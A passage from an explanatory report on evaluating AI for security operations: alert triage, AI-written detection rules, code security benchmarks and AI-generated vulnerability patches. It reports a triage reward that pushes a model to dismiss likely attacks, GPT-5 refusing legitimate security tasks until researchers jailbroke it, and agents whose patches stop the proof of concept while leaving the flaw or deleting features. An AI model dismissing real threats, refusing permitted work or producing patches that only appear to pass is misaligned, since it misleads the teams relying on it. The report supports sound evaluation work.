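Closing an alert earns the model more reward whenever the chance of a real attack is below 40%, so it would do best to close an alert with a 39% chance, which few security managers would accept. After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about attack types it had not seen, compared with 36% before. Canale considers the reward a plausible but unproven explanation, since a fivefold penalty for closing alerts about real attacks had mixed results.

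### How far this represents a real SOC

The simulation was easier than a real SOC in some ways, because every system kept logs and the records linking people to devices and accounts were complete. When Canale tested the detection stages on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found the staged intrusions only once within the limit of 100 false alarms a day. Those records came from a single source, so there was little to connect.

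Attacks were also far more common than in real life. The two-day runs had about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, and 57% of the alerts in the main test were real. Precision would therefore be much lower in an ordinary SOC. The miss rates are more likely to carry over, although a model might behave differently when nearly all alerts are harmless.

The main comparison comes from a single simulated run with 39 detected attacks. Gemini 4 dismissed 12 of them, which is compatible with a true dismissal rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. This is good evidence that a strong model can dismiss many attacks, but a poor estimate of how many it would dismiss elsewhere.

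### Why other tests found fewer misses

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 network alerts, 55 of them real attacks. The models could examine a recording of the network traffic for each alert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed 1 of the 55 attacks, GPT-5 dismissed 3, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini dismissed 8. Claude also flagged 7 of the 80 false alarms as attacks, while GPT-5 flagged none.

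These attacks came from two public datasets full of port scans, password guessing, network floods and similar activity, which tends to leave obvious traces in network traffic. Many of Canale's simulated attackers used valid accounts and did things employees also do for good reasons. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are older than Gemini 4.

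Full investigations were harder than triage. Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which machine the attacker entered first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions correctly per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Small error rates add up over a long investigation. If a model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all of the roughly nine questions in an incident right only 17% of the time. Claude did better, at 32%, partly because its errors clustered. For example, when it failed to extract a malicious file, it also failed the later questions about that file.

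The models failed by giving up, running out of turns, or confidently giving a wrong answer. Confident wrong answers made up about 63% of Claude's failures and 77% of GPT-5's. An analyst can take over an investigation that the AI abandons, but a confident wrong answer gives no sign that anyone needs to step in. GPT-5 also refused some tasks as policy violations until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a SOC, such a refusal could halt an investigation, but analysts would be able to see it.

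Eilertsen and colleagues tested their three-call investigation system, described earlier, with four small models on a password-guessing attack against a web server. With the system's searches, the models labelled the attack benign in only 7 of 400 runs (0% to 4%, depending on the model). Without the searches, when the models had only the alert and a brief log overview, no run identified the attack. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost always answered "uncertain", whereas Gemma 3 labelled the attack benign every time.

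However, all 400 runs used the same attack, so they showed how consistent the models were but not how many kinds of attack they would catch. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time, but it also marked every harmless case as uncertain, so it would have saved the analysts no work.

Some evaluations report only accuracy. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system graded the risk of alerts on a four-level scale, from low to critical, with 94.2% accuracy. That figure counts grading a critical alert as low and grading a low alert as critical as equally bad, although the first error could lead analysts to miss an attack and the second would waste a few minutes.

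The low miss rates are encouraging when attacks are common and leave clear traces, but much less so when intruders log in with stolen passwords and imitate ordinary work.

### How researchers judge AI-written rules

If a detection rule never fires, analysts have no alert to triage. Teams write rules in several formats. Sigma is a common format that they can convert for different SIEMs, YARA describes patterns in malicious files, and Suricata is a program that applies rules to network traffic. A scheduled SIEM query can also serve as a rule.

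The easiest check is whether the software accepts a rule. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), 88% of the AI's queries ran unmodified on two commercial SIEMs. The paper also scored how closely the queries' wording matched reference queries, as did *SynRAG* (2025). Neither check shows whether a query finds the attack. A query with one wrong port number can miss the attack even though it runs and shares nearly all its text with the correct query. An equally good query written another way would get a lower wording score.

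Other evaluations compare a rule's logic with that of a trusted rule. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) separately counted Sigma rules that were logically equivalent to a reference rule and those that only shared at least one attack technique with it. The second standard is weak because two rules can target the same technique but catch entirely different examples of it. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) used an AI judge to score each rule's logic, completeness and selectivity. Several models wrote valid rules for the right logs, but the quality of their logic differed materially.

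The most informative evaluations run the rules. *RulePilot* (2025) did so in Splunk, a widely used SIEM, in addition to comparing text. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) ran Suricata rules from four methods on attack traffic and on harmless traffic from internet-connected devices:

| Method | Attacks detected | Harmless traffic flagged |
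|---|---|---|
| AI writes a specification, and a compiler turns it into a rule | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| RuleXploit (AI writes the rule directly) | 72.7% | 5.3% |
| GRIDAI (AI writes the rule directly) | 69.5% | 0.5% |
| Moreno+ (AI writes the rule directly) | 14.7% | 0.0% |

The first and last methods raised no false alarms, but one missed 18.5% of the attacks and the other missed 85.3%. A team that looked only at false alarms could not tell them apart. Even these results are generous, because the researchers tested the rules on the same attacks they had used to write them.

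For *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on real Microsoft cloud infrastructure and on Linux machines. The AI agents they tested read public reports about such attacks, explored the logs, and wrote a Sigma rule and a query for each of 50 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.64 out of 1. The 16 model configurations averaged 0.59 on the Linux tasks but 0.28 on the cloud tasks, where the evidence was spread across several logs.

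These scores are not detection rates, because 35% of the points were for steps such as finding the right report and exploring the right logs. The rest depended on the quality of the detection, and both false alarms and misses lowered the score. Claude earned about 57% of these points. The benchmark also recorded whether an agent ran at least two successful queries before submitting its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 86% of tasks and GPT-4.1 in 2%. Without the agent's work log, a reviewer can't tell from a finished rule whether the agent ran these queries.

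AI-written rules often seem narrow. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared an AI system's rules for detecting malicious email with those of human experts. The AI's rules caught fewer known attacks but raised far fewer false alarms, as its designers had intended, and were about as brittle as the human ones. The AI also wrote many more helpful comments, which could make its rules easier to review but might also make them look more reliable than they are. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) found that 80% of its AI-written YARA rules each matched fewer than ten malicious packages, although ten rules each matched more than a hundred.

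Narrow rules can still be useful if the team knows how little each one covers. A team can combine many of them, and precise rules waste little time on false alarms.

### A rule that never fires

In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts reviewed AI-written network rules. One expert noticed that a login gateway ran on port 2222, not port 22. (A port is a numbered channel that a network service listens on, and 22 is the usual one for SSH, a remote-login service.) Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a rule to catch password guessing against such a gateway, and the AI writes this Suricata rule:

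```
alert tcp any any -> 10.0.0.5 22 (msg:"SSH password guessing"; flags:S; threshold:type both, track by_src, count 20, seconds 60; sid:1000001;)
```

The rule raises an alert when one address tries to open at least 20 connections to port 22 of the gateway within a minute, but the gateway does not use port 22. Suricata accepts the rule, the threshold is sensible and the label describes the right attack. The team switches it on, and it raises no false alarms in the first week. When an attacker then tries 5,000 passwords on the gateway's port 2222, the rule raises no alert.

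Reviewers have an understandable reason to take the quiet week as a good sign. Suppose that before switching the rule on, the engineer thought it had a 40% chance of working properly, a 40% chance of raising constant false alarms and a 20% chance of never firing. Suppose also that an attack of this kind occurs in 5% of weeks and that a working rule raises no false alarms. After a silent week, the chances become:

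| The rule | Before | After a silent week |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 40% | 66% |
| Raises constant false alarms | 40% | 0% |
| Never fires | 20% | 34% |

The engineer is right to feel more confident, because the lack of alerts has ruled out a noisy rule. But the chance that the rule is useless has also risen, from one in five to about one in three. More weeks without alerts would not help, since they are slightly more likely if the rule is useless than if it works. A single test attack on port 2222 would show within a minute whether the rule works.

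A query that filters on the wrong column fails just as silently, as *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) notes.

In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) measured the gap between valid and working rules. The 17 rules, which came from templates rather than an AI, were meant to catch attacks on AI chatbots. All 17 converted correctly for two SIEMs, but the first version, which looked only for keywords, fired on none of 50 harmful prompts from a public collection. A revised version fired on 30 of the 50, but when Maiorano loaded the rules into a live SIEM, a compatibility workaround reduced that to 15, even though nobody had changed what the rules were supposed to catch.

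Some systems test for silent rules automatically. *Trident* (2026) generated 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples and checked them against labelled files, including whether each rule matched the sample it came from. That check would have caught the port mistake, but it does not show whether a rule will catch the next variant. Conventional rules have this problem too. When Canale tested a set of tuned, conventional rules on attack types written after the tuning, their recall fell from 0.85 to 0.22.

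## How secure is the code that AI writes?

Besides detection rules, security teams ask AI for log parsers, clean-up scripts and small internal tools. A faulty script can give an attacker a new way in, a risk beyond the missed attacks that faulty rules can cause. Most of the evidence about such flaws comes from audits in which researchers ask a model to write ordinary software and then test the code.

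### How an audit works

An audit needs tasks that a programmer can solve either safely or unsafely. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes one from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks. The model has to write a JavaScript function that puts a user's value, such as a preferred language, into the header of a web response. Line breaks separate header lines, so a user who can get a line break into the value can add their own, a risk the task description doesn't mention.

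Al Mamun and Uddin generated five answers with a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and ran a functional test and a security test on each. All five passed the functional test but failed the security test because they didn't block the line break. When the researchers added descriptions of likely weaknesses to the prompt, the model blocked line breaks, but four of its five new answers failed the functional test because they also rejected ordinary lists of languages.

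Newer benchmarks count an answer only if it passes both the functional and the security tests. Otherwise, as Wu, Ge and colleagues point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), a program that did nothing would get a perfect security score.

To find the flaws, auditors can use a static analyser (a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it), working attacks, or expert readers. Each method makes its own mistakes:

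| Method | What it misses | What it overcounts |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Logic errors, faulty login checks, and flaws that appear only when the program runs | Dangerous-looking code that no attacker can reach |
| Working attacks | Any flaw that nobody wrote an attack for | Secure code that fails because the test expects one particular solution |
| Expert review | Flaws the expert overlooks, and all the code the expert has no time to read | Flaws that look serious on the page but that nobody could exploit |

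A static analyser's false alarms and missed vulnerabilities can partly cancel out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and the analyser flags 60% of those and 5% of the safe ones. It flags 120 vulnerable programs and 40 safe ones, for a reported rate of 16%. That is fairly close to the true 20%, although a quarter of the flagged programs are safe and the analyser missed 80 vulnerable ones. An analyser can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how often a model writes insecure code and still be a poor guide to whether a particular script is safe.

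Working attacks give firmer evidence if the tests are good. Wu and colleagues started from an existing collection of tests. Their security experts found that many of these inspected the text of the code, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass if it contained the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program, and kept a security test only if the original vulnerable code failed it and the repaired code passed.

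### From Copilot to coding agents

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool for programmers, on security-relevant tasks and found that about 40% of its answers were vulnerable. Papers still cite that figure, but it describes a version of Copilot that is several generations old.

*BaxBench* (2025) was a harder test, with 392 tasks in which models wrote the server side of a web application. The researchers then ran exploits against the programs that worked. The best of these models, which are also now out of date, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 35% of tasks. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs.

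LSCBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, tests coding agents, which can read a project's files, write code and run it. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six agents to write it again from a description of what it should do. They removed a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 25% of tasks, and the other agents ranged from 16% to just under 25%.

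Insecure answers can look thorough. In one task, an agent called Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read 11 related files, wrote a 207-line program and tested it with 33 checks of its own, fixing a bug with corrupt archives. The program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the standard YAML reader, which attackers can exploit because it lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the reader. A colleague who saw the 33 successful checks would have had little reason to suspect the YAML reader.

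Scores have risen on at least one benchmark. The security company Endor Labs runs agents on SusVibes, a set of tasks that also come from real security fixes. The top score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0% in April 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4%, nearly double the 19.6% of Fable 5.0, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026).

These scores exclude answers that the company judged to be memorised, which is possible because the original fixes are public. With those answers included, Claude Opus 5 would have led with 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 on 41.3%. Memory can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues' experts examined 20 failures by each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

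Veracode, which sells tools for testing and repairing code, reports higher figures. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), more than 100 models passed security tests 56% of the time on average, and GPT-5.5 did best at 68%. The average includes older models because it pools four rounds of testing, but six of the 11 models in the latest round scored only 50% to 53%. The previous year's tasks could each be coded securely or insecurely, and models wrote the insecure version 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

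Veracode concludes that security has stopped improving, but its average can stay flat while the best systems improve, and Endor Labs' scores suggest that the best agents are improving. Veracode's announcement of the report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), says that the company tested models on their own, without the tools that let an agent run and revise its code. Veracode has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, but its figures are well within the range that academic benchmarks report.

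### AI-written code on GitHub

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers picked. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) instead collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from public GitHub projects, each with a comment crediting an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT. A static analyser found at least one weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the 7,117 files that they could analyse. The rate was higher for Python files, at about 16% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for Copilot.

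The 12.1% is much lower than the failure rates in benchmarks, mainly because nobody chose these files for their security risks. A file that only sorts a list of names, for example, has no passwords to mishandle. The analyser also misses many flaws that a working attack would reveal.

Other features of the study push the figure up. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the crediting comment as AI-written, but the first weakness typically appeared 43 lines further down, so a person may have written some of the faulty code. The count also includes milder problems, such as failing to release a resource after use. The sample may be unusual, since people who credit ChatGPT in a comment are perhaps more likely to be students or beginners. The researchers collected the files in February 2024, so the study shows how people used early chatbots and is a weak guide to current agents.

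### Why the benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks that require code to be both working and secure still differ by a factor of three:

| Benchmark | Average length of code | Security instruction | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 10 lines | None | 81.2% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| SusVibes, run by Endor Labs | 175 lines | Follow good security practice | 37.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| LSCBench | 155 to 4,120 lines | None | 25.1% (Claude Fable 5) |
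| LSCBench with a reminder | 155 to 4,120 lines | One sentence | 46.2% (GPT-5.6-Sol) |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Wu and colleagues ranked vulnerabilities by the size of the program and of the eventual fix, then drew mainly on the hardest. The low score therefore applies to difficult cases and does not show that 75% of a team's AI-written scripts are insecure. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar best score, 23.8%, on another set of tasks based on real vulnerabilities, this time in C and C++.

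Within LSCBench, the agents' code was at least as secure when they rebuilt a large part of a program as when they filled in one function, so length alone does not explain the gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function can lead the agent to repeat the original mistake, whereas an agent that designs the whole component can choose its own checks. A team that asks an AI to extend an old, insecure script may have the same problem.

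An average pass rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks, as Veracode's results show. The models it tested passed 83% of tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and 87% of tests for weak cryptography. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a log. The average would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only the first two categories and about 14% if it had tested only the last two.

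Benchmarks also differ in how they treat broken code. On CWEval, 84.7% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers worked and 81.2% both worked and were secure, so about 96% of its working code was secure. On LSCBench without a reminder, 89.1% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers worked and 24.7% both worked and were secure, so about 28% of its working code was secure. The share of working code that is secure is more useful to a reviewer than the share of all answers, because a team will usually notice and discard a script that doesn't run.

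Studies that rely on static analysers add another source of disagreement. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) ran two analysers on code written for 26 Python tasks. They flagged nothing in 54% of first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8 and 31% from the smaller Haiku 4.5. Surikov notes that a clean scan means only that the analysers found none of the patterns they were built to detect. The study did not test whether the code worked.

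### Asking for secure code

The cheapest remedy is to ask for it. Wu and colleagues ran four agents again with one extra sentence, which asked for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

| Agent | Working and secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

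For the first three agents, the one-sentence reminder added 16 to 22 percentage points and hardly affected whether the code worked. These agents could evidently write more secure code than they did by default. A team that leaves out such a reminder misses a large improvement and gains nothing. Still, even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked but was vulnerable in 41% of tasks, down from 64% without it.

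Specific guidance can do more, at least on short tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin built a system that looks up the weaknesses most relevant to a task, writes functional and security tests before the model writes any code, and sends failures back for repair. It accepts a repair only if the functional or security results improve and neither gets worse. The system raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on CWEval from 81.2% to 92.1%. Another method, which showed the model examples of vulnerable and repaired code, lowered the score to 69.6%, mostly because fewer of the answers worked.

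That risk is easy to overlook in studies that count only vulnerabilities. Surikov lists earlier experiments in which better prompts reduced vulnerabilities by as much as 94.5%. Such a reduction is valuable only if the program still does its job. A log parser that rejects every unusual line would be very hard to attack, but it would discard the lines that a SOC most wants to see.

An agent that does more work does not necessarily write safer code. In LSCBench, secure answers mostly took about as many steps as insecure ones. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's secure answers included planning and tests aimed at the particular security problem more often than its insecure answers did. The two findings are compatible because an agent can run dozens of tests without trying an attack. A reviewer can check the agent's work log to see whether it tried one.

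### Is it worse than human code?

None of these scores shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. LSCBench contains only tasks in which a human developer had already written a vulnerability, so the original developers would score zero. The best agent avoided the same mistake a quarter of the time, but comparing the two is unfair to the developers because the benchmark leaves out the code they got right. A fair test would give people and agents the same new tasks, with the same time and instructions.

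Two studies compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who did not, and their results conflicted. According to Schreiber and Tippe's summary, Perry and colleagues found that people using Codex, an early OpenAI model, introduced more vulnerabilities and felt more confident in their code, while Sandoval and colleagues found better security among people with AI help. Both studies involved tools that are now obsolete, so they can't settle whether current agents make code more or less secure.

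Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, repeats a claim that AI-written code has about 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, and attributes it to unnamed secondary analyses of Veracode's data. Veracode's own announcement and summary compare models with one another and give no figure for human-written code. The 2.7 figure should not be treated as evidence because it has no traceable source.

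The right comparison for a security team also depends on who would otherwise write the code. An experienced engineer might write a safer script than the AI, while an analyst with little programming experience might write a less safe one. Often nobody would write it, and the team would keep doing the task by hand. Any flaw in the script is then an added risk, which the team has to weigh against the time saved and the mistakes people make when they do the task manually.

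### Log parsers, response scripts and access policies

None of the audits cited here directly examined log parsers, response scripts or access policies. *BaxBench* comes closest, since its 28 kinds of application include a logger and a monitor, but both are web applications. SOC scripts are also often written in shell or PowerShell, and access policies usually have their own formats. LSCBench covers seven general-purpose languages but not shell, PowerShell or policy formats, and Schreiber and Tippe filtered out configuration files and analysed no shell scripts.

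The best available guide to the security of AI-written defensive tools is how agents handle the weaknesses that defensive code is likely to have. The percentages below come from LSCBench runs without the reminder and combine the results of all six agents. The examples are hypothetical.

| Weakness | Working and secure | How it could appear in defensive code |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 23.9% | A response script runs a command that an attacker hid in a log entry. |
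| Access control | 18.3% | Any employee can use an internal tool that unlocks accounts. |
| Input validation | 14.6% | A malformed entry crashes the log parser, and the SOC stops receiving logs. |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch an address it should refuse) | 2.4% | A tool that opens suspicious links follows one to a private company server. |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | An incident report includes passwords that an application had written to its log. |

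The last two figures come from only seven and eight vulnerabilities, but no agent secured more than 5% of its answers in either category, and the reminder barely helped. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each defence requires. Careful programmers check the size of a block of memory by habit, and so do good agents. But an agent can't tell from the code alone which addresses a tool should refuse to open or which details a report should leave out. It has to think about how people will use and attack the program, or someone has to tell it.

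Consider a script that locks an account after ten failed logins. It reads the account name from the log and passes it to `usermod -L`, the Linux command that locks an account. An AI might write the Python line in either of these ways:

```
os.system("usermod -L " + name)
subprocess.run(["usermod", "-L", name])
```

Both lines lock the account `alice`, so both pass an ordinary test. The first passes the whole text to the system's command interpreter, which treats anything after a semicolon as a new command. An attacker who tries to log in ten times as `x; reboot` would make the server restart without guessing a password. The script needs administrator rights to lock accounts, so the attacker could also run much more harmful commands. The second line passes the name as a single item, so the semicolon does nothing.

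The second version still has a flaw that static analysers are unlikely to report, because the code does what the team asked for. An attacker can deliberately fail ten logins with the SOC administrator's username, and the script will lock the administrator out. To prevent this, the team has to specify in the prompt which accounts the script must never lock. A specific rule like this may work better than a general reminder to be secure, but LSCBench did not test that.

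This example also shows why a flaw can matter more in defensive code than elsewhere. Many internal scripts are hard for outsiders to reach, but a log parser reads text that attackers write. Veracode's 12% pass rate for log injection is therefore worrying. In one log-writing task from CWEval, a model's first draft handled an ordinary message correctly but left line breaks in place, which would let an attacker make one entry look like two. Canale's attacks on AI triage worked by putting cover stories into single log fields. With log injection, an attacker might be able to forge a complete entry, such as a record that an administrator had approved the activity.

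AI-written scripts can also bring in other people's code. Trent describes a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues in which about 5% of the software packages recommended by commercial models, and 22% of those recommended by open models, did not exist. When the researchers repeated the same prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for someone to install it. The rates for current models may be lower, but someone should still make the simple check that each new package is real and reputable before the script runs with administrator rights.

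Feedback on access policies is one-sided, as it is for alert verdicts. If an AI-written policy gives a backup program too little access, the first backup fails and someone soon fixes the policy. If the policy lets the program read every folder when it needs only one, the backups run and nobody notices. To find the excess permission, the team has to log in as the backup program and try to open a folder it should not be able to read.

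## Do AI-generated patches fix the vulnerability?

An AI that repairs a reported vulnerability starts with more help than one that writes a script from scratch. It usually has the faulty program, a proof of concept (PoC) that crashes it and a report of where the crash happened, and it can rerun the PoC to check whether a change stops the crash. The best agents' patches now stop the PoC almost every time, but far fewer both remove the flaw and leave the rest of the program working.

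### How to validate a patch

Take the earlier example of a program that trusts the length stated in an image file. A thorough check of a patch for it has five steps:

1. Compile the patched program. This catches patches with coding errors and little else.
2. Run the project's own tests. These show whether familiar features still work, but developers usually wrote them before anyone knew about the flaw, so they may not exercise the code around it.
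3. Replay the PoC. Engineers often do this with a sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program and reports illegal uses of memory, including some that cause no visible crash.
4. Try related attacks. A fuzzer, which generates large numbers of altered inputs, makes variants of the PoC. The engineer keeps the variants that crash the unpatched program and runs them on the patched one.
5. Compare behaviour on harmless inputs. The engineer gives ordinary images to the patched program and to a version with a trusted fix, and checks that the results match.

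A patch that rejects only the PoC image would fail at the fourth step. If a patch instead rejects every large image, it might block all the attacks, and the comparison on harmless images would be the step most likely to reveal the problem.

Outside a benchmark, engineers have no trusted fix to compare an AI-generated patch with, because if they had one, they would use it. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. This helps, but a correct patch sometimes has to change how the program handles ordinary input, so an engineer still has to judge which differences are mistakes.

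### A crash in one place and an error in another

Shen and colleagues examine a real flaw, CVE-2022-1276, for which an AI agent patched the wrong part of the program. The flaw was in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler turns a program's text into simple instructions, which its virtual machine then carries out.

The compiler and the virtual machine need the same rule for passing arguments, the values a program gives a function. With 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler leaves them side by side. With 15 or more, it packs them into a single array (a list), which the virtual machine unpacks.

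The compiler mishandled arguments when a program replaced part of a string with a new value and supplied a keyword argument (one with a label) at the same time. The new value and the keyword argument take up two places, so the compiler should pack the arguments into an array once there are 13 others. It correctly set the limit to 13, but a later line compared the count with 14, so with exactly 13 other arguments it left all 15 loose. The virtual machine counted 15, treated the first loose argument as the address of an array, and read memory it should not have accessed.

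mruby's developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The AI agent left the compiler alone and added a check at the crash site in the virtual machine, which tests whether the first argument really is an array. This is how the agent's version behaves when the compiler makes its mistake:

| What the program assigns to | Unpatched mruby | With the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a string (the PoC) | Reads invalid memory | No longer crashes |
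| Part of an array | Reads invalid memory | Reads invalid memory |
| Part of a string, when the first argument happens to be an array | Uses the wrong arguments without crashing | Uses the wrong arguments without crashing |

The agent guarded only one of several routines in the virtual machine that read arguments this way, so assigning to part of an array still fails. A fuzzer could find that attack. The agent's check also accepts a first argument that is an array, which the virtual machine then unpacks as if it were the whole argument list. This second error doesn't cause a crash, so only comparing results would reveal it.

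The agent looked in the wrong place for an understandable reason. A crash report lists the functions that were running at the moment of the crash, and the compiler had already finished by then. A reviewer who starts from the same report will find a sensible-looking check in a function the report lists.

### How many patches pass a full check

Agents very often patch at the crash site. Shen and colleagues first ran OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs. The agent stopped the PoC in 97.3% of tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function named in the crash report. In the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function named in the crash report.

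Memorization probably also improved the agents' results. The original fixes are public, and on average about 25% of the patches from three agents were nearly identical to them. A memorized fix may be good, but agents can't have memorized fixes for newly reported flaws.

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to remove both shortcuts. Its 213 tasks come from 32 projects, and the correct fix for each task lies outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that the historical patch no longer fitted. They also checked every reference fix by hand, because some of the security fixes listed in a public dataset had not removed the flaw.

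To find related attacks, the researchers ran two kinds of fuzzing for ten minutes each. One started from the proof of concept (PoC) and followed its path through the program before branching off. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. Ordinary fuzzing, which explores the program more widely, found a median of four.

AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 patching tasks that Meta released in 2025, tests patches against more than the original proof-of-concept exploit. But it relies on ordinary fuzzing, which according to Shen and colleagues rarely produces further attacks on the same flaw. It also compares the internal state of individual functions, so it can reject a good patch that reaches the same result in a different way. Both criticisms come from Shen and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark, though their fuzzing results support the first.

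The researchers tested 11 agents on PatchBench, including these five. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models:

| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Also stopped related attacks | Passed full validation | Wrong, as a share of patches that stopped the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
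| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 43% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
| RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 36% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the PoC but only 45.3% passed full validation, so checking the PoC alone would have overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. GPT-5 stopped almost as many PoCs as GPT-5.6 Sol but solved far fewer tasks, so a team that compared the two only by rerunning PoCs would have rated them about equally good.

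RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its patches were slightly more dependable than Codex's. The security company Theori built it for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and it can stop without a patch when the model is not confident. Out of 100 flaws like these, Codex would give a reviewer about 97 patches that stop the PoC, of which 59 would be good and 38 bad. RoboDuck would give about 47, of which 30 would be good and 17 bad, and it would visibly fail on the other 53 flaws. Codex is clearly more useful to a team that can tell good patches from bad. The choice is harder for a team that merges any patch that stops the PoC, because Codex would leave it with more than twice as many flaws it wrongly believes are fixed.

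Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks.

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed validation, 41 had the same fault as the mruby patch. They added a check near the crash but left other routes to the flaw open. Other agents stopped the crash by removing the feature. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, one agent stopped an overflow by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. A SOC that relied on those details for monitoring would have lost them, even though the PoC would have run without a crash.

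Strict validation can also reject a correct patch, so Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and found that all 18 were wrong. Wrongly accepted patches were more common, since about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the flaw in place. The true success rate on these tasks is therefore probably nearer 55% than 59%.

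That rate applies to an unusually hard group of flaws. PatchBench includes only flaws that developers fixed in code that did not appear in the crash report, which was true of fewer than a third of the tasks in SEC-bench. An agent should do better on an ordinary mix of flaws, many of which originate where the program crashes.

### Reviewing 630 patches by hand

For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech tested agents on a more ordinary mix of 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which experts had planted new flaws in open-source C and Java programs. The researchers had not picked the flaws for difficulty, and there was no public fix that an agent could have memorized.

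They ran ten combinations of agent and model, all current in February 2026, which produced 630 patches. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, an automatic check compiled the program, ran its tests and replayed the PoC, and the agent received any error messages before trying again. The team then reviewed the patches by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% from the best combinations and about 40% from the weakest were wrong. In an earlier study, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, fixed 33 of the same 63 flaws, and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. The agents had clearly improved within about a year, but each combination ran only once, so differences of a few patches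 between them mean little.

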